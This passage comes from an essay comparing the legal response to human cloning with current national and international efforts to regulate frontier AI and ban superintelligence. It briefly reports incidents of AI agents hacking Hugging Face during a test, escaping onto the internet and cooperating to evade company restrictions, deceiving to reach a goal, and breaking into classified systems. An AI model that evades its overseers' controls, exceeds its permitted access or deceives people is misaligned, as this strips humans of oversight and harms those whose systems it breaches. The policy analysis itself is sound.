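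By September 2026, the panel had an alarming incident to report from that summer, when AI agents in a test run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives the sequence of events at the September General Assembly.

On Monday 21 September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents wanted stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common model-testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

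The hack produced a statement about as quickly as Dolly did, within a few months and at a meeting already scheduled. The WHO's resolution represented nearly every country, while only 22 countries, 11% of the UN's members, joined this statement, and the United States was not going to join them. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but asked for laws. Each country could act alone on everything he listed, including licensing, liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. A country without an AI industry could still shut unsafe companies out of its market, as he suggests, though only the loss of a large market would worry those companies much.

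### Britain's plan for 2027

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a worldwide agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the position in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The planned agreement, which the government calls the "Manchester Compact", would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. According to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current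 safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, where nearly all frontier AI is built, and its summit gives negotiators a deadline. But its leaders normally act by consensus, and they issue non-binding political declarations. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China on board.

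In November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit hosted by Britain. Fifteen months later, at a summit in Paris, China signed a broader statement, but the United States and Britain refused to. The G20 can also act without the United States, as it did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when the other members adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. But an agreement on frontier AI would be much less useful without the United States, which has most of the leading companies.

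If Trump's objection is to an international body with powers over American companies, a statement of principle might still be possible, because hardly anyone will argue in public for losing control of AI. The difficulty would be agreeing on what human control rules out. A government could sign and still let its companies use AI to design the next generation of AI, arguing that people supervise the process. "Human control" would then be as open to interpretation as "human dignity" was in the 2005 declaration, which governments that permitted research cloning and governments that wanted to outlaw it could both read as consistent with their own policies.

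Waiting for other countries to agree can also delay national legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces an AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament. With cloning, Britain did the reverse, relying on its own law and staying out of the European treaty. Most other countries did not wait for the UN either, and any that had would still have no ban. The case for waiting is stronger with AI, because a country that acts alone in restricting its developers may lose them to another. That risk is much smaller for requirements such as incident reporting, which the EU, California and New York have already imposed without an international agreement.

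## Whether the bans explain why no one has been cloned

Almost thirty years after the Dolly announcement, nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The bans may have prevented one, but there are other possible explanations, including a taboo among scientists and doctors, a procedure too difficult or dangerous to carry out, and weak demand. This matters for AI because the quick cloning laws are a good model only if they changed what people did.

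### What scientists could do, and when

Sheep turned out to be much easier to clone than monkeys or people. In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely describes a long run of failures in which researchers put a body cell into an emptied human or monkey egg, but the embryo divided a few times and died before the fifth or sixth day, too early to yield stem cells. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo Suk seemed to have solved the problem. His second paper reported 11 stem cell lines from 185 human eggs, but by the end of 2005 his results were found to be fraudulent.

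Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. In 2007 it obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos, but it could not produce a baby monkey. According to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, the group reported in 2010 that it had transferred 67 cloned embryos to ten females. Five became pregnant, but only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and that pregnancy miscarried after 81 days.

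The same group made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, using caffeine in the culture medium, and a year later repeated the result with cells from adults. In January 2018 a Chinese team under Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first two monkeys cloned by the Dolly technique.

| Period | State of the science | People who announced plans to clone a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2012 | No cloned human embryo had yielded stem cells | Seed, Clonaid, Antinori, Zavos |
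| 2013 to 2017 | Cloned human embryos yielded stem cells, but no monkey pregnancy had succeeded | None known |
| 2018 onwards | Two cloned monkeys born | None confirmed |

The people who wanted to clone a child in the years after Dolly lacked the skill, and when others later acquired some of it, nobody was announcing plans. Technical difficulty is enough to explain why no child was cloned before 2013. The gaps in the law during those years, such as Britain's nineteen days in 2001 and Russia's almost three years from 2007, are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a ban lapsed today.

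The monkey experiment gives a rough idea of how large an attempt to clone a human would now need to be. The Chinese team got two live births from about 80 embryos, or 2.5%, which is close to Dolly's one lamb from 29 implanted embryos. If human embryos did equally well, the chance of at least one birth from *n* embryos would be 1 − 0.975<sup>*n*</sup>, so a clinic would need 28 embryos for an even chance and 91 for a 90% chance. From 91 embryos it could expect about seven pregnancies, of which four or five would fail, and an attempt on that scale would be hard to keep secret.

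Two births are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the rate for cloning an adult is probably lower. According to Futurism's *Meat Space*, scientists have cloned primates only from fetal cells, whereas Dolly was cloned from an adult's cell.

The bans might have made human cloning harder by keeping anyone from practising it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from the research group AI Impacts, reports that this happened with nuclear power. When regulation and protest cut the number of new plants after 1970, engineers also learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. Cloning fits this pattern poorly, because the bans on human cloning left researchers free to work on monkeys, and it still took them 21 years after Dolly's announcement to clone one.

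### The people who said they would do it

Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos both said they had started pregnancies with cloned embryos, but neither announced a birth. On 27 December 2002 Brigitte Boisselier of Clonaid told a press conference in Florida that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before, and by 2004 the company claimed 14 cloned children.

Nobody outside the company ever tested any of the babies it claimed to have cloned. Boisselier agreed to let Michael Guillen, a former science editor at ABC News, choose independent experts to compare the DNA of one mother and child, but the company then withdrew the offer. It said the parents feared losing the baby because Bernard Siegel, the lawyer who later lobbied for research cloning at the UN, had asked a Florida court to appoint a guardian for her. Boisselier testified that the child was living in Israel but gave the court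 no evidence of it.

If the parents existed, their fear would have been reasonable, but the claimed success rate is also hard to believe. Clonaid reported ten implantations in 2002 and five births by early February 2003. Fifteen years later, experienced scientists with a large supply of monkeys produced two births from about 80 cloned embryos.

The FDA's inspection of Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia in 2001 is the clearest case of American officials stopping a cloning project. The inspectors found modern equipment, inadequate records, and a graduate student's attempts to extract eggs from slaughterhouse cow ovaries. The project was probably nowhere near a human embryo, so the FDA may have driven abroad a group that would have failed anyway.

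### Why nobody seems to have tried since 2013

Greely was more surprised that nobody was announcing an attempt than that nobody had succeeded. By 2020 scientists had known for nearly seven years how to clone a human embryo, many countries had never banned reproductive cloning, and there were still grieving parents and vain billionaires who might want a clone. He called this a real mystery and invited readers to solve it.

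If law were the main obstacle, someone would probably have set up in a country without a ban, as Clonaid said it had done in the Bahamas. In 2008, Hayes could find no ban in 133 countries. Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon is an even better test. The state has never had a cloning law and there is no federal ban, so the only specific legal barrier to implanting one of his embryos was the FDA's disputed claim of authority. Greely found no sign that Mitalipov or anyone else had tried to start a pregnancy.

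Professional taboo is a better explanation here. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, described in a 2024 essay how it works in an ordinary university. A team that secretly cloned a child would have to lie to its review board and falsify its annual reports. The university would dismiss everyone involved, including tenured professors, and the junior researchers would never find another job. The experiment would also most likely fail.

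The taboo does not seem to have come from the law, since scientists themselves asked for a ban. Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that 63 science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning before a UN meeting, while asking governments to allow research cloning. Danger is one of the main reasons for the taboo, so difficulty and taboo are not really independent explanations, and a safer technique could weaken both.

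Demand for human cloning is harder to judge. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge: "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it." The market for cloned animals suggests modest interest in cloning. Scientists have cloned at least 25 species, but Genetic Savings & Clone, which tried to sell cloned cats and dogs in the mid-2000s, failed as a business, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A skeptical view of the still far-fetched idea of human cloning* (2025). Other firms that clone pets, livestock and polo ponies have survived, though Greely says their markets are not large. A few people have been willing to pay for a cloned child, including the West Virginia couple who put $500,000 into Clonaid's laboratory in the hope of copying their dead son.

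Demand for cloned embryos in research has also fallen, because since 2007 scientists have been able to reprogram a patient's skin cells into stem cells instead. Respectable laboratories therefore have much less reason to master human nuclear transfer, the technique anyone trying to clone a child would need.

A different kind of customer for cloning may be appearing. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the founder of the company R3 Bio had promoted "body replacement cloning", growing brainless human clones to supply organs or a new body. According to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, the evidence includes a 2023 letter to stakeholders bearing the founder's signature. R3 Bio called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false". If the report is right, it supports Greely's suggestion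 that the customers might be billionaires who want to live forever.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is a useful comparison because it faced similar laws and taboos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, and that two babies had been born. A third was born some months later.

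He Jiankui needed only to add an editing step to ordinary IVF, and he did so about six years after scientists first described CRISPR as an editing tool. But someone who wants to clone a child has to make an embryo by a method that usually fails, and then hope it survives pregnancy.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison at the end of 2019 for practising medicine illegally. In December 2020, 25 months after his announcement, China's legislature made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. This was China's first criminal ban on reproductive cloning, and it came almost 24 years after Dolly, in response to gene editing rather than cloning. The health ministry had prohibited cloning long before, but only by regulation.

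He was an outlier in a field where governments largely agreed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* describes a 2020 survey of 106 countries. Seventy-five prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and none permitted it. Three had rules that the researchers could not classify, and 28 had no relevant policy. As with cloning, governments were more divided about laboratory work. Eleven countries permitted editing embryos without starting a pregnancy, 23 prohibited it at least in part, and 56 had no policy.

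| | Reproductive cloning | Heritable gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Countries known to prohibit it | 59 (2008) | 75 (2020) |
| Countries that expressly permitted it | 0 | 0 |
| Main technical problem | Most embryos and pregnancies fail | Edits can miss their target or reach only some cells |
| Companies openly seeking permission | None known | At least one |
| Verified children | 0 | 3 |

The comparison counts against the view that the law alone explains why no one has been cloned. Both practices faced widespread bans, but only the one that a single scientist could manage with existing clinics has happened. The laws may still have limited that practice. No one is known to have imitated He Jiankui in eight years, and Greely thought that He's prison sentence might frighten some ambitious scientists, or at least make them more careful about where they worked.

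Editing will also be a better test of the law than cloning in future, because some people want to sell it. In June 2026 American scientists reported editing human embryos with a more precise technique, without intending a pregnancy (Dattaro, 2026, *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a ‘gateway’ to ethically questionable uses*). *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) profiled Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that repairing disease genes in embryos is worth the risk. No similar company is campaigning to legalize cloned children.

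### Cloning as a precedent for stopping superintelligence

Some people who want to halt the most advanced AI cite cloning as proof that societies can choose not to develop a technology. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, lists human cloning and the genetic engineering of future generations among the technologies humanity has declined to develop. He proposes to treat superhuman general AI the same way, with hard limits on the computation that companies may use to train and run it.

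Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues more broadly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that economic pressure to build things is weaker than people assume, and that countries often hold back without a treaty. Her examples include cloning and genetic manipulation of humans, which she believes would make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them.

Karpf uses human cloning to argue against the idea that technology is inevitable. He found that WIRED, an American technology magazine, told readers between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was coming whether they liked it or not. Its February 2001 cover predicted a human clone within twelve months. One businessman told the magazine that somebody had surely done it already because it was "too bloody easy". His company lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed. Karpf thinks that calling a technology inevitable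 lets its promoters discuss when it will arrive without explaining why anyone should want it. He thinks OpenAI does the same when it says that somebody else will build human-level AI if it does not.

Other campaigners for a ban rely on different precedents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say in their online supplement *Can a technology really be stopped?* that governments restrict nuclear power, medicines and housing too much, which they take as proof that governments can restrict AI. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they cite nuclear non-proliferation, including the American strike on Iran in June 2025, as evidence that states can enforce a ban, militarily if necessary.

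Miotti's treaty article of June 2026 does not mention cloning either. It appeared in *Persuasion*, which carries Francis Fukuyama's column. Miotti also compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, because both need a large industrial process that outsiders can watch. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines for producing them, and satellites can photograph the data centres. Cloning needs only a laboratory, eggs and willing women, so its history includes no example of successful monitoring by inspectors.

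### Objections to the comparison

The argument from cloning to superintelligence depends on four claims:

- People were able to clone a child.
- Somebody had a strong incentive to do it.
- Laws and norms were what held them back.
- Similar laws and norms would hold back AI companies.

The science undermines the claim about ability for the whole period up to 2013 and limits what Karpf's examples can prove. WIRED's forecasters were wrong partly because they underestimated how difficult the biology was, and a forecast about AI can fail for the same reason only if AI proves as difficult to develop. So far, developers have kept producing more capable models by using more computation and better algorithms.

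The claim about incentives is probably the weakest. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people. Miotti points out that OpenAI's chief executive has called his company "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. No industry of any size ever tried to clone people. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Reproductive cloning hardly qualifies, since nobody has shown who would have earned much from it.

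AI Impacts' published case studies are better evidence for restraint. Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. But the benefits would be spread across the world, and the group admits it is unclear who could have captured them. It expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture, and notes that Microsoft had already invested $10 billion in OpenAI.

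Karpf's explanation of the cloning story has the same difficulty. He says that private investors avoid uncertain basic research, so a technology without public money and respectable laboratories doesn't get developed. This explains well why Richard Seed never built his clinic, but AI developers have the money, the laboratories and the staff.

Grace's partial answer is that if superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, then building it has no value to them and there is no real temptation to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the obstacle is ignorance of the danger, not an inability to stop a technology. These arguments work only if the companies come to believe the warning, and most evidently think they can manage the risk or that a rival would be worse. People who considered cloning a child did not need convincing of the danger, because they could look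 at the dead lambs and calves.

The claim that laws and norms held people back is partly right. He Jiankui's experiment shows that they do not stop everyone, but the behaviour of Mitalipov and his colleagues suggests that a professional norm can restrain researchers where there is little law. Such norms depend on a small community, however. AI Impacts found that geoengineering was nearly unmentionable among climate scientists until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and that the number of papers on it then rose more than twentyfold within two years. There are far more AI researchers than there were embryologists in 1997, and many have already built careers on the work that a taboo would condemn.

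Even a norm as strong as the one against cloning might not be enough for AI. A scientist who breaks the cloning taboo produces one child, and the harm stops there. A single AI system could endanger the whole world if the warnings are right, and its owner could easily copy it onto other machines. AI Impacts makes a similar point by contrast with nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a regime that stops most plants prevents most of the risk. It also doubts that an inspector could easily tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine.

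Supporters of a ban reply that it would need to cover only very large concentrations of chips, at least at first, and would leave home computers and existing chatbots alone. Miotti's supply-chain argument supports this for now. But he warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller hardware could make superintelligence cheap enough to escape monitoring, in which case the reply would weaken the longer governments waited.

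Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, makes an objection that challenges none of the four claims, only the conclusion that governments should act now. In 2023 he argued that debate about AI's threat to human existence was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. Events have weakened his argument, at least for present dangers, because a system can evidently be dangerous without learning in the way he has in mind. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency, who said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

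The cloning bans were also premature by LeCun's standard, since most of them came before anyone had cloned even a monkey. Bans on reproductive cloning alone did little harm by coming early. British scientists continued to apply for licences to clone embryos after 2001, because Parliament had forbidden only placing a cloned embryo in a woman. Stopping the largest AI training runs would also delay the useful models they produce, so acting too early would do far more harm. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delay until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

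## How soon states legislated on frontier AI

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, 16 of the 30 countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's cloning survey had a general law on AI. Four years after Dolly, only 4 of the 22 countries without an earlier ban had prohibited human cloning. AI law looks faster mainly because a single European Union act covers 14 of the 16 countries. AI laws also restrict less than the cloning bans did, since they set conditions on how companies build and sell AI but don't stop them from making it more capable. Two bills, one American and one British, would ban superintelligence, but neither has become law.

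### Where to start the clock

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022. The release was a trigger event, much like the Dolly announcement, because politicians who had paid little attention to AI could now use it themselves. Unlike Dolly, a sheep that prompted laws about people, ChatGPT was itself one of the products that the new laws cover. AI legislators therefore had an existing product to regulate, which should have made their work easier.

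Countries look much slower if the count starts before ChatGPT. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, years before many specialists had expected it. Four years after that match, none of the thirty countries had a general AI law, and after eight years only Peru did. The EU took 3.1 years counting from April 2021, when the European Commission proposed its law, instead of 1.5 years from ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT is still the best match for Dolly, because its release brought the subject to most governments at once.

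| Measure | Enacted | Years after ChatGPT | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru's law to promote AI | 5 July 2023 | 0.6 | July 2023; detailed rules in September 2025 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 10 July 2023 | 0.6 | 15 August 2023 |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 1.5 | 1 August 2024, with duties in stages |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 2.1 | 22 January 2026 |
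| Japan's AI promotion act | 28 May 2025 | 2.5 | June to September 2025 |

### What the laws require

The quickest official response used an older law, as Britain's did after Dolly. 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the service there for about a month. The authority relied on the EU's privacy rules, so no legislature had to vote.

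China's regulators were the first to write rules for generative AI. They published a draft in April 2023 and the final version three months later. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must use lawful training data, keep forbidden political content out of the answers, and submit any service that could influence public opinion for a security assessment. The measures exempt research and systems not offered to the public in China, so they do not limit how capable a model may become in the laboratory. The regulators had issued rules on deepfakes five days before ChatGPT came out, which gave them a text to build on.

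The EU also had a law in progress. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared, and they added such a chapter. Switzerland and UNESCO had also responded quickly to Dolly by adding to drafts already in progress.

| Date | Step in the EU |
|---|---|
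| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the text |
| June 2024 | The Act is signed |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of these models begins |
| August 2026 | Original date for most rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring |

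Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a systemic risk when the compute used to train a model exceeds a threshold. Breaches can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

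In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. It did not propose delaying the duties on general-purpose models. Acting early caused a problem here, because the EU had set dates for rules before the technical standards companies needed to follow them were ready.

South Korea's act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of AI in sensitive fields such as health care. Developers of models above a compute threshold must assess and reduce safety risks. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's milder act sets up a government headquarters for AI policy, asks companies to cooperate with it, and contains no penalties.

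### Bills that Britain and Canada did not pass

The British Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election, but its ministers kept postponing a bill and had not introduced one by December 2025. A private member's bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), had its first reading in the House of Lords in March 2025 but did not become law.

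By summer 2026 ministers were describing other plans. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" meant to help the country benefit from AI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September Lord Wood, answering for the Foreign Office, said that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does little about a model that becomes dangerous during training, before anyone uses it.

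*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The government has no legal right to examine a model before release, developers have no duty to report incidents, and nobody can order a company to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' agreement. The EU's AI Act already requires incident reports for the riskiest models and lets the Commission restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

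Twelve days later Burnham put his G20 plan ahead of a British AI bill. Business Quarter reports that he is aiming for agreement at the summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that governments might need safeguards sooner. The government is relying partly on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which, according to the Prime Minister's Office, will bring data centres under cyber security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham conceded that the bill does not fully deal with AI. If ministers wait for the summit before introducing an AI bill, Britain will take at least five years to legislate after ChatGPT, compared with the four years and nine months Parliament took to ban reproductive cloning after Dolly.

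Canada had a bill before Parliament when ChatGPT came out, as it had when Dolly was announced. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have regulated "high-impact" AI, with heavy fines and prison for the worst conduct. Ministers proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, and it lapsed, as Canada's first cloning bill had. Having a bill already under way helped the EU and Switzerland, but it seems to help little if a government cannot get the bill to a vote.

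### The thirty countries again

The recount uses the same rule as for cloning, counting statutes but not regulations or guidelines. It also excludes laws on a single problem, such as the American act against fake sexual images.

| Position at the end of November 2026 | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the EU AI Act | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden | 14 |
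| General AI statute of their own | Peru, South Korea | 2 |
| Binding regulations only | China | 1 |
| Government bill lapsed or postponed | Canada, United Kingdom | 2 |
| Likely to adopt the EU Act | Iceland, Norway | 2 |
| No general AI statute known | Australia, India, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, Switzerland, Thailand, United States | 9 |

Iceland and Norway take over much EU law through the European Economic Area agreement, which extends the EU's single market to them. In 2025, Norway consulted the public on a law to adopt the AI Act. Each country that adopts the Act adds one to the total. The United States has state laws and executive measures but no federal statute on frontier AI.

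Whether Peru counts is doubtful, because its law of July 2023 mainly declares that the country should promote AI and puts few duties on anyone. The government's detailed rules, which prohibit some uses and regulate others, followed more than two years later. Even South Korea's act would fail a stricter test that required fines to be enforceable within four years of ChatGPT's release, because its grace period on fines was still running then.

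The total is therefore fifteen countries (50%), or sixteen (53%) with Peru. The cloning share at four years was 18%, using the corrected dates. Part of the gap arises because the cloning figure excludes eight countries that had a ban before Dolly, seven of them European. Other ways of counting change the result a good deal.

| Way of counting at four years | AI | AI without Peru |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty countries | 16 of 30 (53%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
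| Only the 22 countries in the cloning figure | 10 of 22 (45%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| The EU counted as one legislature | 3 of 17 (18%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| National statutes only | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

Most of the AI figure comes from one law, the EU's AI Act. If the EU is counted once, legislatures acted no faster on AI than on cloning. The last row adds Italy, which passed its own AI law in September 2025 to supplement the EU's, and leaves out the other thirteen EU countries.

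The AI Act binds people in all fourteen countries, so 53% is the right figure for the share of countries with a law, but it is a poor measure of how quickly a typical national parliament responds. After Dolly, the EU could not pass a comparable law for its members, because national parliaments controlled the criminal law on embryos. It could legislate on patents, and in July 1998, less than seventeen months after the Dolly announcement, it barred patents on processes for cloning human beings by adding a clause to a directive already in progress. The EU adopted the AI Act eighteen months after ChatGPT's release.

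At least 32 countries, or about 17% of UN members, have a general AI law: the 27 EU members, South Korea, Japan, Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Four years after Dolly, about 6% had a law on human cloning. Outside the EU, the share with an AI law is 3%, although this count probably misses a few countries.

The larger difference is that the cloning statutes banned an act, whereas the AI statutes require developers to test, document, label and report. The EU's Act does prohibit some uses of AI, such as scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, but these uses were already possible in 2024. None of the sixteen countries has banned building a more capable model. The AI share after four years is therefore zero if, for a strict comparison with the cloning bans, we count only prohibitions on something that nobody has yet made.

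### Bills to ban superintelligence

Legislators in two countries have proposed prohibiting superintelligence. Their bills came less than a year after the 2025 call for such a prohibition and about three years and nine months after ChatGPT's release. By contrast, the first American cloning bill came days after Dolly was announced.

The American bill's sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and presented its details on 23 September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. Miotti's group, ControlAI, wrote it, but the version before Parliament may differ in some details from ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

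| | American bill | British bill (ControlAI's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by making the government, armed forces, police or intelligence services ineffective |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |
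| Penalty for a company | "Corporate death penalty" | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Other restrictions | Pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has rules in place | Limits on dangerous skills, automated AI research and the supply of computing power |

### How far the American bill would reach

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human ability, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Most definitions set a higher bar. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and OpenAI's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban could cover a product already on the market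 and would not be an anticipatory law. News reports describe the bar as exceeding human ability, however, so whether the ban would cover Astra may depend on the bill's exact wording.

The bill would also prohibit "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Some current systems can probably do at least one of these. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentions a recent disclosure that an AI tool used deception to reach its objective.

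All other frontier AI work would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Britain's embryo law of 1990 also required a licence in advance, but hardly anyone had to stop work when it passed, while the pause would halt the main business of several very large companies.

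The sponsors cited a July 2026 incident. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and cooperated to evade the company's restrictions. The sponsors also quoted promises by OpenAI and Meta to stop developing a system they could not make safe, and by Anthropic to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises. A company could reply that it had promised to judge the danger itself. Casar objects to that arrangement, saying that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

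Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Some critics told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, a task Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, but the domestic pause would take effect without waiting for an agreement.

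Cappelletti judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lapses when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How far the British bill would reach

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, not by comparison with human intelligence. A court could not easily test this before somebody built the system, so the draft relies on warning signs. Ministers would have to list four "precursor skills" that a system might perform without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Anyone who recklessly risked developing superintelligence would commit an offence, and the draft presumes a substantial risk if their work has materially improved one of these skills.

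The presumption makes the law enforceable, but it would also cover work done for other purposes. A model that gets better at breaking into networks also gets better at finding the flaws that defenders need to repair, and good intentions are explicitly no defence under the draft. A developer could avoid conviction by showing that it had taken the risk seriously and acted as a reasonable expert would. Ministers would prescribe the precautions, publish their reasons for thinking them adequate and no wider than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months.

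A separate offence covers automated AI research, meaning AI that carries out a substantial part of AI development with real autonomy. It carries the same penalties as building superintelligence, up to life in prison. A company could stay within the law by having a person specify or approve the methods before each important stage. The draft sets no standard for how closely that person must understand what they approve, so a hurried signature might be enough.

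The largest suppliers of computing power would also have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one uses and, where known, for what purpose. All suppliers would have to report suspected offences. The draft needs correcting, because the penalty clause for ignoring the prescribed precautions cites a subsection about ministers' reviews instead of the one that creates the offence.

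Britain's emergency cloning act of 2001 banned only the last step, implantation. Training an AI system has no equivalent step, so ControlAI's draft has to restrict much earlier stages of the work. Its effect on research would be closer to that of the total cloning bans that passed the US House but never the Senate.

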